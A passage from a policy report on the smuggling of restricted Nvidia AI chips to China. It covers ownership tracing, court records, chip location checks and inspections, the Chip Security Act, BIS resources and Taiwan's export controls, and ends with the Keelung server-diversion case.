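Even expensive servers could have been legal, because Nvidia was lawfully selling H20s to China until April 2025 and some of those chips may have arrived in servers from Malaysia. The analyst would need to check whether the expensive imports continued while Washington was blocking H20 sales. If they did, and re-exports were too small to explain them, there would be good reason to ask Malaysian customs to examine individual exporters. Trade totals cannot show which shipments were illegal, because they do not include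 company names, chip models or licences.

### Who owns Megaspeed?

Company registries help when an analyst has a company's name and wants to know who is behind it. They normally list directors, addresses, past names and, in many places, shareholders. But the person who ultimately benefits may be several companies up the ownership chain, and some of those companies may be registered in countries that do not publish shareholders.

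According to *Covert Compute*, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and has "a web of ultimate beneficial owners" that may have ties to China. A Chinese director, a shared address or a former Chinese parent can each be a reason to look for hidden control, but none of them proves it. Proof would require a shareholder register that traces Megaspeed to a Chinese owner, or an agreement that gives a Chinese company power over Megaspeed's decisions.

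Megaspeed split from its Chinese parent, 7Road, in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. 7Road has ties to state-backed investors. Megaspeed listed Alice Huang as managing director for its first eight months, then removed her from that role in its filings. Its director at the time of the article was a Singaporean based in Shanghai.

These filings show when a formal role changed, but someone can keep running a company after stepping down as a director, and a former parent company may have no influence. Claims about 7Road's ties to the state have also become stronger as they were repeated. Senator Cotton's office (2025) called 7Road "Chinese government-owned" in an October letter to the commerce secretary. Ties to state-backed investors could mean anything from a small stake to full control, and the difference matters to anyone assessing Megaspeed.

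Tracing 7Road's ownership soon leads offshore. crhk.guru's *7Road Holdings Limited*, a reseller's copy of a Hong Kong registry entry, lists a Cayman Islands company that registered in Hong Kong in March 2018. The entry gives the company's registration numbers and status but no owners. It labels a June 2026 filing a "Name Change" but lists only one company name, past or present. The label may just describe the type of form, and an analyst would need the original document to find out. The company's link to Megaspeed's former parent also needs checking, because companies with different owners can have the same name.

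Registries are more useful when they keep a company's past records in one place. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes two American companies with Chinese parents that buy advanced chips from Nvidia. One is a "preferred partner" of Nvidia's, and the other changed its name after the United States blacklisted its parent. A search for the blacklisted name might miss the American company, but its registration number normally stays the same. Chinese ownership gives Nvidia a reason to ask where the chips are, but it does not prove that either company sent them to China.

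### Court files and sales listings

Court files contain evidence that public records lack, such as private messages, bank transfers and warehouse photographs, but they arrive late. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) described a WeChat message, apparently a draft pitch for new clients, that a New York marketing executive, Matthew Kelly, had allegedly sent his business partner in March 2024. By the time the article appeared, smugglers were trying to buy different chips.

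Prosecutors include what they need to support the charges, so a court file can leave obvious questions unanswered. The Wire China reports that the court documents in the Hao Global case do not name the Shenzhen company that bought the first order. A researcher studying Chinese demand would probably care more about that company than about the American shell company.

Online listings appear immediately and show that somebody is trying to sell restricted hardware, but they are poor evidence that the seller has it. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* reports that the Financial Times found images on Chinese social media of boxed server racks with Supermicro and ASUS logos. Both companies said they did not know how their products had reached the black market, and the newspaper did not accuse them of involvement.

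A logo on a box proves little, because the Super Micro defendants allegedly put real labels on thousands of replicas. A photograph with a readable serial number is better evidence, because the manufacturer can check who first bought that machine. But sellers can copy a real number from another machine, so an investigator would also want a recent video of the server running. Listings are probably most useful for following prices and new models. If Chinese dealers suddenly start offering many B200s at falling prices, supply has probably increased, even if every dealer exaggerates their stock.

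### Looking at buildings and chips

Satellite companies sell images sharp enough to show a data centre's construction, cooling equipment and electrical substation. An analyst can use them to estimate how much power the site could use and set a rough upper limit on the number of chips. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts at full load. The 50,000 processors that Nvidia reportedly could not find at Megaspeed's sites would fill 6,250 such servers and need more than 60 megawatts, before cooling. A single building using that much power would be hard to hide, but the servers would be much easier to hide if they were spread across fifty smaller buildings or switched off in a warehouse.

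The roof looks the same whether the servers below contain Nvidia or Huawei chips. Images are therefore more useful for testing a claim about a site than for discovering smuggling. If a buyer says it has installed 10,000 chips in a building with a 2-megawatt connection, the claim is almost certainly false. Even if the connection is large enough, the analyst still knows almost nothing about what is inside the building.

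Evidence from inside a data centre is much more useful than a tender or a satellite image, neither of which can establish that chips are in China and in use. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia Blackwell chips at a very large data centre in Shanghai with links to Alice Huang, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). If the report is right, an innocent explanation is hard to think of, since the United States has not opened Blackwell sales to China. But the report alone does not show who exported the chips, or whether they were among those missing from Megaspeed.

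In a laboratory teardown, engineers remove a chip's packaging, photograph its circuits under a microscope and compare their size and structure with those of chips from known factories. TechInsights' teardown of a Huawei processor exposed the Sophgo scheme, which no purchase notice or customs record had revealed.

A TSMC die found in a teardown of a Huawei product may be old stock, because TSMC lawfully made chips for Huawei until September 2020. The die is suspicious only if TSMC made it later or the design is newer. Date codes on the package help, but they may show when a factory assembled the processor rather than when TSMC made the die. The laboratory also has to obtain a processor, and one processor cannot show how many others contain the same die. In the Sophgo case, that number had to come from other sources.

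### Records that disappear

Chinese procurement notices are useful only while buyers keep publishing them and foreigners can access them. The PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. Because of this, and because the documents are sensitive, the researchers do not cite individual requests in their report and ask readers with questions to contact them. Omitting the citations may protect the source, but it makes the findings harder for other researchers to check.

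Company data has also become harder to get. In 2022 and 2023, several Chinese business databases began limiting what users abroad could see. A foreign analyst who finds Shaanxi Bosuan in a notice may now need someone in China to look up its shareholders, or may have to pay a company such as WireScreen that has collected the data.

Chinese companies also have good reasons to publish less. *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Brazil, 2025) describes a note in which the law firm King & Wood Mallesons advised clients to avoid public statements that might prompt an American investigation. The firm also told them to identify their military customers and consider separating that business from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but a company that follows it will be harder to find.

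The records that remain come disproportionately from buyers who were careless or did not expect consequences, which is an example of survivorship bias. Analysts count a management school that names the H200 in a public notice but may miss a weapons laboratory that asks for a "domestic AI server." Costello found that procurement records often disguised American processors inside supposedly domestic Chinese servers, and that military buyers increasingly used intermediaries and rented computing power. Small universities may therefore look more important in public data than they are.

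The bias also makes trends hard to interpret. In 2024 C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. If a similar search next year finds only three, American enforcement might be working, or buyers might have stopped naming the chips. Researchers can partly distinguish these explanations by following the same institutions over time. A university that stops mentioning Nvidia but keeps buying eight-processor servers at the same price is probably still buying similar hardware and describing it differently. If it stops publishing server purchases altogether, researchers can no longer tell from public records which explanation is right. They can at least save every notice on the day it appears, so that they still have evidence of the university's past purchases if the notices are later deleted.

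## What can inspections and location checks on chips show?

Public records can show that a company bought a restricted chip, but they rarely show where the chip is now. To find out, somebody has to visit the chip, have its owner send it in, or get a response from it over a network.

Avellar and Grunewald separate three questions: where a chip is, who has it, and what they are using it for. A check on one can miss a problem with another. A perfect location check would have found nothing wrong with the B200s that ByteDance used in Malaysia. In the Company-1 case, Super Micro's auditors had a customer's name and address but needed to know whether the servers were still there.

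The two researchers rate ten methods that they think could be working within about a year. They call a method highly effective if state-backed buyers, companies using fronts and smuggling brokers would all find it hard to evade. A low rating means a moderately well-funded smuggler could defeat the method alone. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results. The table simplifies the ratings and combines some similar methods.

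| Check | Question | Reliability | Intrusiveness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Where? | Low | Low | Staff time, though software can do much of the work |
| Site visits | Where? | High | High | Travel and skilled inspectors |
| Video inspections | Where? | Medium | Medium | Secure cameras and auditors' time |
| Return requests | Where? | High | Medium | Storage and trained staff near the chips |
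| Timing a chip's replies | Where? | High | Low | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers |
| Customer checks | Who? | Medium | Low | Research into owners |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | What for? | Low | Low | Local research |
| Cloud audits | What for? | Medium | Medium | Record-keeping by cloud companies |

Document checks are the easiest to start. An auditor picks some chips at random and follows their invoices, air waybills and warehouse records from the manufacturer to the data centre. But people can forge documents, and foreign resellers may refuse to share theirs. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see document checks mainly as a way to confirm that American companies are not selling directly to forbidden customers. Such checks would miss most known smuggling schemes, because the direct customer in those schemes looked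 acceptable.

### Looking at the chips

During a site visit, an inspector compares the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with a list of what should be there, but BIS often lacks a good list. Licence applications and export filings show which chips companies shipped over the years, but not which ones are at a given site today. Foreign data centres pre-approved under a special BIS programme must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require such logs.

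In the Commerce Department's check on Company-1, inspectors allegedly saw replica servers with real labels, so a "high" rating for site visits may seem generous. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, examine labels for tampering and check the people they meet against a list of names submitted beforehand. The best test is to switch on a few randomly chosen servers and have their chips prove their identity cryptographically, which an empty case with a genuine label could not do. This takes longer than reading labels, but inspectors would not need to do it for every server.

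Video inspections let auditors check chips without travelling to the site. Fixed cameras can watch a server room continuously, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material. Or an auditor can direct an employee with a camera around the building, choosing which racks to open and asking the employee to hold up a code. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, the auditor also needs to make unpredictable requests and get footage that the camera has cryptographically signed.

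Inspections can also miss activity at sites that inspectors don't visit. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Similarly, an inspector counting servers in a Thai warehouse might find that some were missing, but the count would not reveal an undeclared data centre in Shanghai.

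In a return request, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, so an inspector would not have to travel to them. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time.

A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If a share *m* of an owner's chips is missing, the chance that *n* random requests include at least one missing chip is about:

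1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If half of a company's chips are missing, five return requests have a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip. A 95% chance takes 29 requests if a tenth of the chips are missing, and about 300 if only 1% are. Return requests would therefore work well against a company that had sent most of its chips to China, but much less well against one that had sold a few.

Return requests should cause only modest disruption. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. Sending it 29 return requests would increase that number by nearly two-thirds, more than the small fraction Avellar and Grunewald expect, but would affect only 0.3% of its chips. The harder part is that BIS would first need a registry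 of serial numbers and owners, including owners who bought from foreign resellers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting at a few posts in high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Timing a chip's reply

A chip can also help prove its location. In delay-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals have a maximum speed, so a quick reply must have come from nearby.

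Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The message has to travel to the chip and back, so only half the total time counts towards the distance:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 2 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 400 kilometres through optical fibre. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds, so no network equipment could make a chip in Hong Kong answer in 4.

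The server must also verify that the reply came from the right chip. Otherwise, an ordinary computer in Singapore could reply on behalf of a chip in Hong Kong. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key for this purpose. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it digitally with its key, and the server checks the signature against the chip's public key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the signature in advance. Because every chip has a different key, stealing one key does not let a smuggler fake replies from all the other chips.

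A slow reply proves much less about where a chip is, because the network may be busy, the cable may take an indirect route, the chip may take a while to sign, or the owner may delay the reply deliberately. A reply after 30 milliseconds puts the chip within 3,000 kilometres of Singapore, an area that also includes Hong Kong. The test can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. An honest owner can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since ordinary delays only make a chip look farther away than it is.

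A server has to be close enough to a chip for the reply time to rule out China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply to a server in Singapore in under 20 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. That leaves plenty of room for ordinary delays if the chip is in a Singapore data centre. Taiwan is harder because Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is only about 250 kilometres from Taipei, and a reply from there could in theory take as little as 2.5 milliseconds. A server in Taipei would need a faster reply than that to rule out Fuzhou, so it would have to be close to the data centre, and the chip would have to sign quickly. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

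The biggest gap in location checks is that a chip cannot respond while it is in transit, in a warehouse or disconnected from the network. A chip that doesn't respond could be in a box in Malaysia or running in Shanghai. Regulators would need to set a deadline for the first response and decide what happens if a chip misses it. In the Super Micro case, months without a response from thousands of servers would have been a good reason to visit Company-1 and switch some on. Servers would also fail to respond if a customer's building was behind schedule, so regulators could not tell the two cases apart without checking.

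The method also depends on keeping the chips' keys and the trusted servers secure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that on-chip location checks would probably need better protection against tampering, while physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access. Their study considered governments that might cheat on a treaty. The traders who relabelled Nvidia chips in New York warehouses would probably struggle to extract thousands of secret keys, but a state laboratory might manage it. Avellar and Grunewald's high rating seems optimistic for state-backed buyers, whom it is also supposed to cover.

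### Nvidia's software and hidden trackers

Engineers have built a basic version of the timing check for the H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The feature will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The Decoder, a technology news site, says Nvidia officially markets it as a tool for managing fleets of chips.

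In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to use the software, so it could help an honest customer prove where its chips are, but a company hiding its chips has a reason not to use it.

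The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, wrote in March 2026 that compulsory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed computer chips, says that Nvidia was more positive in private. He says the company responded to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing. Foster supports compulsory checks, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. But Nvidia's own product is good evidence that the basic method is feasible, though it doesn't show whether the method can withstand determined tampering.

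American authorities have also secretly placed location devices in selected shipments under investigation, according to Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. People in the supply chain said the devices were usually in the packaging of servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. Reuters could not establish how often investigators had used them.

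These trackers can follow a shipment while its chips are switched off, when timing checks don't work. But a tracker in the packaging shows only where the packaging went, so investigators still need other evidence of where the server ended up. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia responded, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." That is consistent with the Reuters report, which described government devices in the packaging of other companies' servers.

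### Checking customers and cloud companies

Sellers already collect basic information about their customers, but for risky orders Avellar and Grunewald want them to also identify the customer's owners and directors, get the address where the chips will run, and check every name against the US restriction lists. Such a review might have raised questions about Hao Global, Hsu's shell company. Software can search company records, but it can miss a hidden owner if its data are old or incomplete. The check happens before the sale, so it can't show what the customer does later.

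Independent auditors could confirm that sellers made these enquiries. They could also check whether a customer's stated use for the chips fits its known business. A small biology laboratory that wants thousands of AI chips should have to explain why. A front company posing as a cloud provider could explain the same order much more easily, because cloud providers normally need many chips.

When Avellar and Grunewald wrote their paper, BIS did not directly regulate cloud access, and they treated cloud audits as a tool for possible future rules. The audits are more useful now because the November 2026 rule on remote access has made it important to know how much computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies.

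An auditor can use allocation logs, bills and usage records to calculate how much work a customer's chips did:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

This total would matter for a limit on the size of training runs. The November rule instead limits computing capacity, so an auditor mainly needs to know how many chips the customers could use. Suppose a provider says that its Chinese customers have access to 300 B200s, just below the threshold of about 330. Over a 30-day month, 300 chips can supply at most 216,000 chip-hours. If the provider billed those customers for 400,000 chip-hours, they must have had access to at least 556 chips.

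A cloud provider cannot tell from its usage records that a customer with a German name is acting for a Chinese company, or that the same company is renting from four other providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. Usage records also contain little information about what the chips were calculating.

### The Chip Security Act

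Congress may soon require some of these checks through the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Some accounts mistakenly describe that vote as passage by Congress.

The act's supporters have since got it into the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had removed an obstacle the week before by approving the export-control measures. The act was not yet law as of 9 December, but The Business Times reported that day that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

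A June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed that the Commerce Department report on suitable methods within 210 days, publish draft rules within 270 days and impose requirements within a year. Exported AI chips for data centres would then need a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably detect illegal diversion. If the final act keeps that timetable, the department should impose the requirements by December 2027.

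Huizenga's text lets the department accept regular site audits, timed replies or another reliable method, so not every chip would need electronic tracking. The department could also accept an American-headquartered company's statement that it controls and can account for all its chips, so Microsoft or Amazon might have to do much less than a new Malaysian cloud company.

One gap is that the requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu told Lenovo that his first order was for an American user, so on paper those chips would have needed no check. Nvidia could add the feature to all its chips anyway, but the text would not require it to.

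Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill describes site audits as "periodic" but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports the concern. Prosecutors say people prepared replica servers for the December 2025 inspection the day before. Rehman also objects that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirements, and that improved mechanisms might take about four years. Commerce can act before the deadlines, but the bill does not require it to.

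Both the committee's version and Huizenga's allow the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but neither requires it to. The record should be required, because return requests would be impossible without it and an inspector can't easily spot a missing chip without knowing that it should be there.

### Security, privacy and sales

New software that answers outside messages gives attackers another target, and customers may fear that it could switch their chips off. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20 chip. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia chips could track their location and "remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*).

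According to The Decoder, Nvidia denied installing back doors, and software experts have said that location checks are possible without weakening a chip's security. A timing check needs a signature and a clock, but the server does not have to read the customer's data or have any control over the chip. Beijing also has reasons to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, and a working location check would make smuggling harder.

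The fear of a remote switch does have some basis, because Foster originally told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed. Huizenga's later text states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, hardware changes or anything that would meaningfully weaken cybersecurity. Nvidia could reassure customers more by letting independent experts inspect the location software, since buyers would otherwise have to take the company's word that the software does nothing else.

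The loss of privacy depends on the method. Scher and Thiergart note that an on-chip check might reveal only a chip's general location. A site visit or a cloud audit exposes much more about a company's business, and a registry of every chip's owner would be valuable to competitors and spies. Some countries also restrict what data can leave their territory. Huizenga's text requires the department to take such laws into account when it writes the rules.

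Chip companies also worry that if American chips come with inspections and location checks, some foreign customers may prefer a supplier with fewer requirements. Huizenga's text lets the department waive the requirements only if it finds that they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that its other powers cannot solve the problem.

Verification could increase lawful sales. According to the original U.S. House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), better detection would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. That seems plausible now that most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence. A Malaysian company that can show every month where its chips are gives BIS a better reason to approve its next order. But the benefit depends on BIS approving orders more quickly, which Huizenga's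 text does not guarantee.

### Can BIS follow up?

Every method here produces warnings that somebody has to investigate. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap, and say outdated technology makes enforcement harder. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the agency's resources "extremely constrained".

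The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the act would create work for only ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would have to finalise regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress, which would leave little time to visit data centres in Malaysia.

BIS would therefore need others to do most of the routine checking. Avellar and Grunewald propose a system of accredited private auditors, which does not exist yet. In the Super Micro case, Steven Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. To reduce that risk, BIS should choose the auditors, though sellers and data centres could pay for the audits. BIS could also send its own staff to repeat a few audits at short notice.

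More end-use checks would help only if inspectors did them well. Prosecutors' account of the check at Company-1, the best-documented recent one, is discouraging. Inspectors might learn more from ten visits in which they switch on randomly chosen servers than from a hundred in which they match stickers to a list.

BIS has a stronger record of penalising large companies. Seagate's $300 million penalty and Applied Materials' $252.5 million penalty together exceed the agency's budget request for 2027. But large settlements do not automatically pay for more inspectors. According to the Congressional Budget Office, penalties count as government revenue, and the government can spend only a portion of them without a further decision by Congress.

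Small smugglers are harder to deter this way, since a shell company can close and a dealer in Shenzhen can ignore a fine. The government relies more on arrests and seizures against them. Fortune reports that it is seeking to keep 50 H200s that law enforcement stopped before they could leave the country. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to lead to penalties for very few additional people or companies.

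It makes sense to give much of the work of tracking chips to Nvidia, the server builders and the big cloud companies, because they have the most to lose from a penalty and already have the sales records and technical means. For example, the government could require Nvidia to report every exported chip that has not responded to a location check within six months of delivery, which would give BIS a list of places to inspect first. Huizenga's text would allow but not require the Commerce Department to demand reports when a check fails.

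## What can Taiwan see and enforce?

Taiwan is the world's largest producer of advanced AI chips, and its companies also build and ship many of the servers that hold them. Restricted hardware often passes through Taiwan before anyone diverts it, so Taiwanese companies and officials hold evidence that BIS could not easily collect itself. Taiwan has had less power to act on that evidence, and in mid-2026 sending an AI server to China without permission was still not a crime under Taiwanese law.

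### Who holds the records

TSMC knows who ordered a chip, how many it made and where it sent them, although the Sophgo orders showed that it may not know who designed the chip. A server builder knows each machine's serial number, buyer and declared user. Exporters must tell Taiwan's customs the type, value and destination of their goods. For controlled goods, they also need a permit from the International Trade Administration, an agency of the economy ministry.

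| Record | Who holds it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry orders | TSMC and other foundries | No |
| Server orders, end-user statements and site inspections | Server builders, distributors and Nvidia | No |
| Export declarations | Customs | Only as trade totals |
| Export permits and statements of use | International Trade Administration | No |
| List of restricted foreign entities | International Trade Administration | Yes |
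| Company directors and capital | Economy ministry | Yes |
| Reviews of Chinese investment | Economy ministry | Totals and some decisions |
| Investigations of Chinese recruitment | Prosecutors and investigators | Mostly after charges or a judgment |

The public records are most useful to a researcher who already has a name to look up. OpenSanctions, a database of restricted people and companies, copies Taiwan's entity list daily from a file that the trade administration publishes. The company register can show who runs a Taiwanese firm, but finding out what the firm exported requires asking customs.

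Court judgments show how some investigations of unapproved Chinese businesses end. In *刑事判決 113年度易字第776號* (August 2025), the Hsinchu District Court (臺灣新竹地方法院) fined a technology company NT$500,000 (about $17,000). It sentenced the company's head to six months in prison, with the option of paying NT$1,000 a day instead (about $6,000 in total). In *刑事判決 113年度審易字第4973號* (June 2025), the New Taipei District Court (臺灣新北地方法院) gave the representative of a company registered in the British Virgin Islands a suspended three-month sentence. Both courts applied the law that bars Chinese companies from doing business in Taiwan without permission. Prosecutors also use this law against remote poaching. A large chip designer could treat penalties this small as a business expense. The judgments are still useful to researchers because they name the companies.

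### The Strategic High-Tech Commodities system

Taiwan has run its export-control system, called Strategic High-Tech Commodities (SHTC), since 1994, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that writes about export compliance. Exporters need a permit for goods on a control list. Since 2004, a "catch-all" rule has required a permit for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Exporters also need a permit to supply covered goods to foreign organisations named on a separate entity list.

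The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, describes how officials apply these rules (監察院, 2026). The trade administration checks the stated use and user in each application, and customs officers look for controlled goods being exported without a permit. Those officers have to recognise a controlled machine when they see one. The Industrial Technology Research Institute, a large public laboratory, has identified such goods for the ministry for about 20 years. In February 2024 the ministry opened a database of past findings, and a year later it added a filter that customs had requested. The database should help officers with an unfamiliar machine that is honestly described, but much less with a server that the export papers call an adapter.

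Officials also get statements about some goods entering Taiwan. To get an international import certificate, an importer must file a statement of use and the transaction papers, according to 經濟部's *戰略性高科技貨品輸出入管理辦法部分條文修正草案條文對照表*, a table of amendments to the SHTC rules. The certificate, which lasts a year, helps a foreign supplier show its own government where the goods are going. If a machine imported under a certificate left Taiwan a few months later, officials could compare its import and export papers.

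In June 2025 Taiwan's economy ministry added 601 organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to its entity list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs strategic high technology goods export entity management list*. The trade administration said "the Customs will not release" a shipment to a listed organisation if the exporter has no licence, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Adds Huawei, SMIC, Hundreds More to Its Entity List* (2025). American rules had already stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei, but the listing gave Taiwan its own legal grounds to stop shipments. This matters most for smaller suppliers whose products contain little American technology.

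Taiwan's export controls still cover less than the American ones. The Diplomat (2025) describes both the list of goods and the list of users as traditionally "far narrower in scope than U.S. controls". The catch-all rule doesn't fill the gap, because it would be hard to argue, for example, that eight Nvidia chips sold to a Chinese video company contribute to a nuclear weapon.

Taiwan has kept adding to both lists. A later update named another 279 entities, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation*, and by September 2025 the entity list had more than 10,800 entries. Taiwan added 18 items to the list of goods on 11 February 2026, according to Hamamoto's *Taiwan SHTC List*. They were advanced 3D printers, quantum computers, and tools for making and inspecting advanced chips, but not AI servers.

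The heaviest penalty under the Foreign Trade Act is five years in prison, for sending controlled goods to a restricted destination without a permit. Lesser violations can bring an administrative fine or a suspension of the company's right to trade. These penalties apply to an unlisted product only if the catch-all rule or the entity list applies.

### How closely the entity lists match

In August 2026 Wang Tsai-yi, a non-resident fellow at the Taipei think tank DSET, published *Alignment and Challenge*, a comparison of the Taiwanese and American entity lists. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports that 1,490 entities were on both lists by the end of 2025. Taiwan had also listed 55% of the entities that the United States listed between 2018 and 2025, and 79.7% of those it listed between 2023 and 2025. The rate jumped to about 61% in 2022, after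 Russia invaded Ukraine, and has stayed above 70% since. Japan's list, measured the same way, includes only about 7% of the American entries.

These are high rates for a government that decides each listing itself, but they still leave many entities out. Taiwan and the United States have both listed the same 1,204 entities since 2018. If that is 55% of the American additions, Taiwan's list lacks about 970 others. The 10,800 entries on Taiwan's list do not make up for this, because only about one in seven is also on the American list.

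Wang's main concern is the older entries. The United States listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, in 2018, but Taiwan never did. Reports have since suggested that the company could serve as an "underground fab" for Huawei. Wang told Focus Taiwan that a Taiwanese supplier that sells to Fujian Jinhua does not break Taiwan's end-user rules, though it might break another rule, depending on the product.

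Wang wants the trade administration to compare the two lists, concentrating on American entries from before 2022, and to add the most important ones to Taiwan's list rather than copy them all. This would need no new law, since the ministry made the large June 2025 revision without one, and it seems an easy and sensible first step. Checking recent entries would also be useful, because Taiwan has left out one in five of the American additions since 2023. The percentages count every entity equally, so they don't show whether the missing fifth are minor traders or important chip factories.

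### The Keelung case

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, charged employees of Nvidia and Super Micro over servers that had gone to China. The case concerns 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that the United States does not allow China to buy. Everything below is the prosecutors' account unless otherwise stated.

The two companies had stricter checks than Lenovo seems to have applied to Alan Hao Hsu. Super Micro's Taiwan branch sold these servers only to whitelisted buyers, who had to sign an agreement not to pass them to sanctioned parties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies also had to inspect the buyer's installation site.

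Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader, got onto the whitelist and ordered 130 servers through a distributor called Albatron. It said it would install them in rented space at a Taiwanese data centre belonging to Chief Telecom. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that the site had too little electricity and bandwidth. At about 14 kilowatts each, the servers would have needed nearly 2 megawatts, so an honest inspector should have noticed the power shortage. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, surnamed Chang, allegedly told Nvidia that the required checks were complete, and Super Micro agreed to the sale.

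The servers then left in stages. Flying Tiger received two, but its first buyer could not pay, so Albatron's chief executive allegedly found it a Chinese buyer. The second deal was for 64 servers. A Super Micro sales manager tipped off a trader, who brought in another Chinese buyer, and the manager and a Super Micro colleague allegedly agreed to share the proceeds. A third deal covered the last 64 servers.

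Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan, and some allegedly created fake websites. The other 56 were also supposed to go to a company in Japan, but Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them, according to Lee and Blanchard's *Nine indicted over AI server exports*.

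Assuming eight chips each, the 74 servers held 592 B300s, or roughly 1,500 H100-equivalents if a B300 counts the same as a B200. This is about 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But prosecutors put the profit at more than $21.2 million, about $286,000 a server or $36,000 a chip, more than the average price Hsu paid Lenovo for his older models. A smuggler making this much can afford to pay several insiders. Some Super Micro employees received bonuses worth tens of thousands of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* (2026).

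News reports put the number of defendants at eight or nine. Prosecutors charged eight people over the exports: the Nvidia manager, two Super Micro sales managers, Albatron's chief executive, a Chief Telecom project manager, a customs broker, the trader and Flying Tiger's president. The ninth, who runs an electronics company, faces charges only in a related case. That defendant allegedly issued false invoices to hide the proceeds, which cost Albatron about NT$39 million. Two of the eight are also defendants in that case. Prosecutors could not find a tenth suspect, the person in charge of Flying Tiger, and so had not charged that person by late August.

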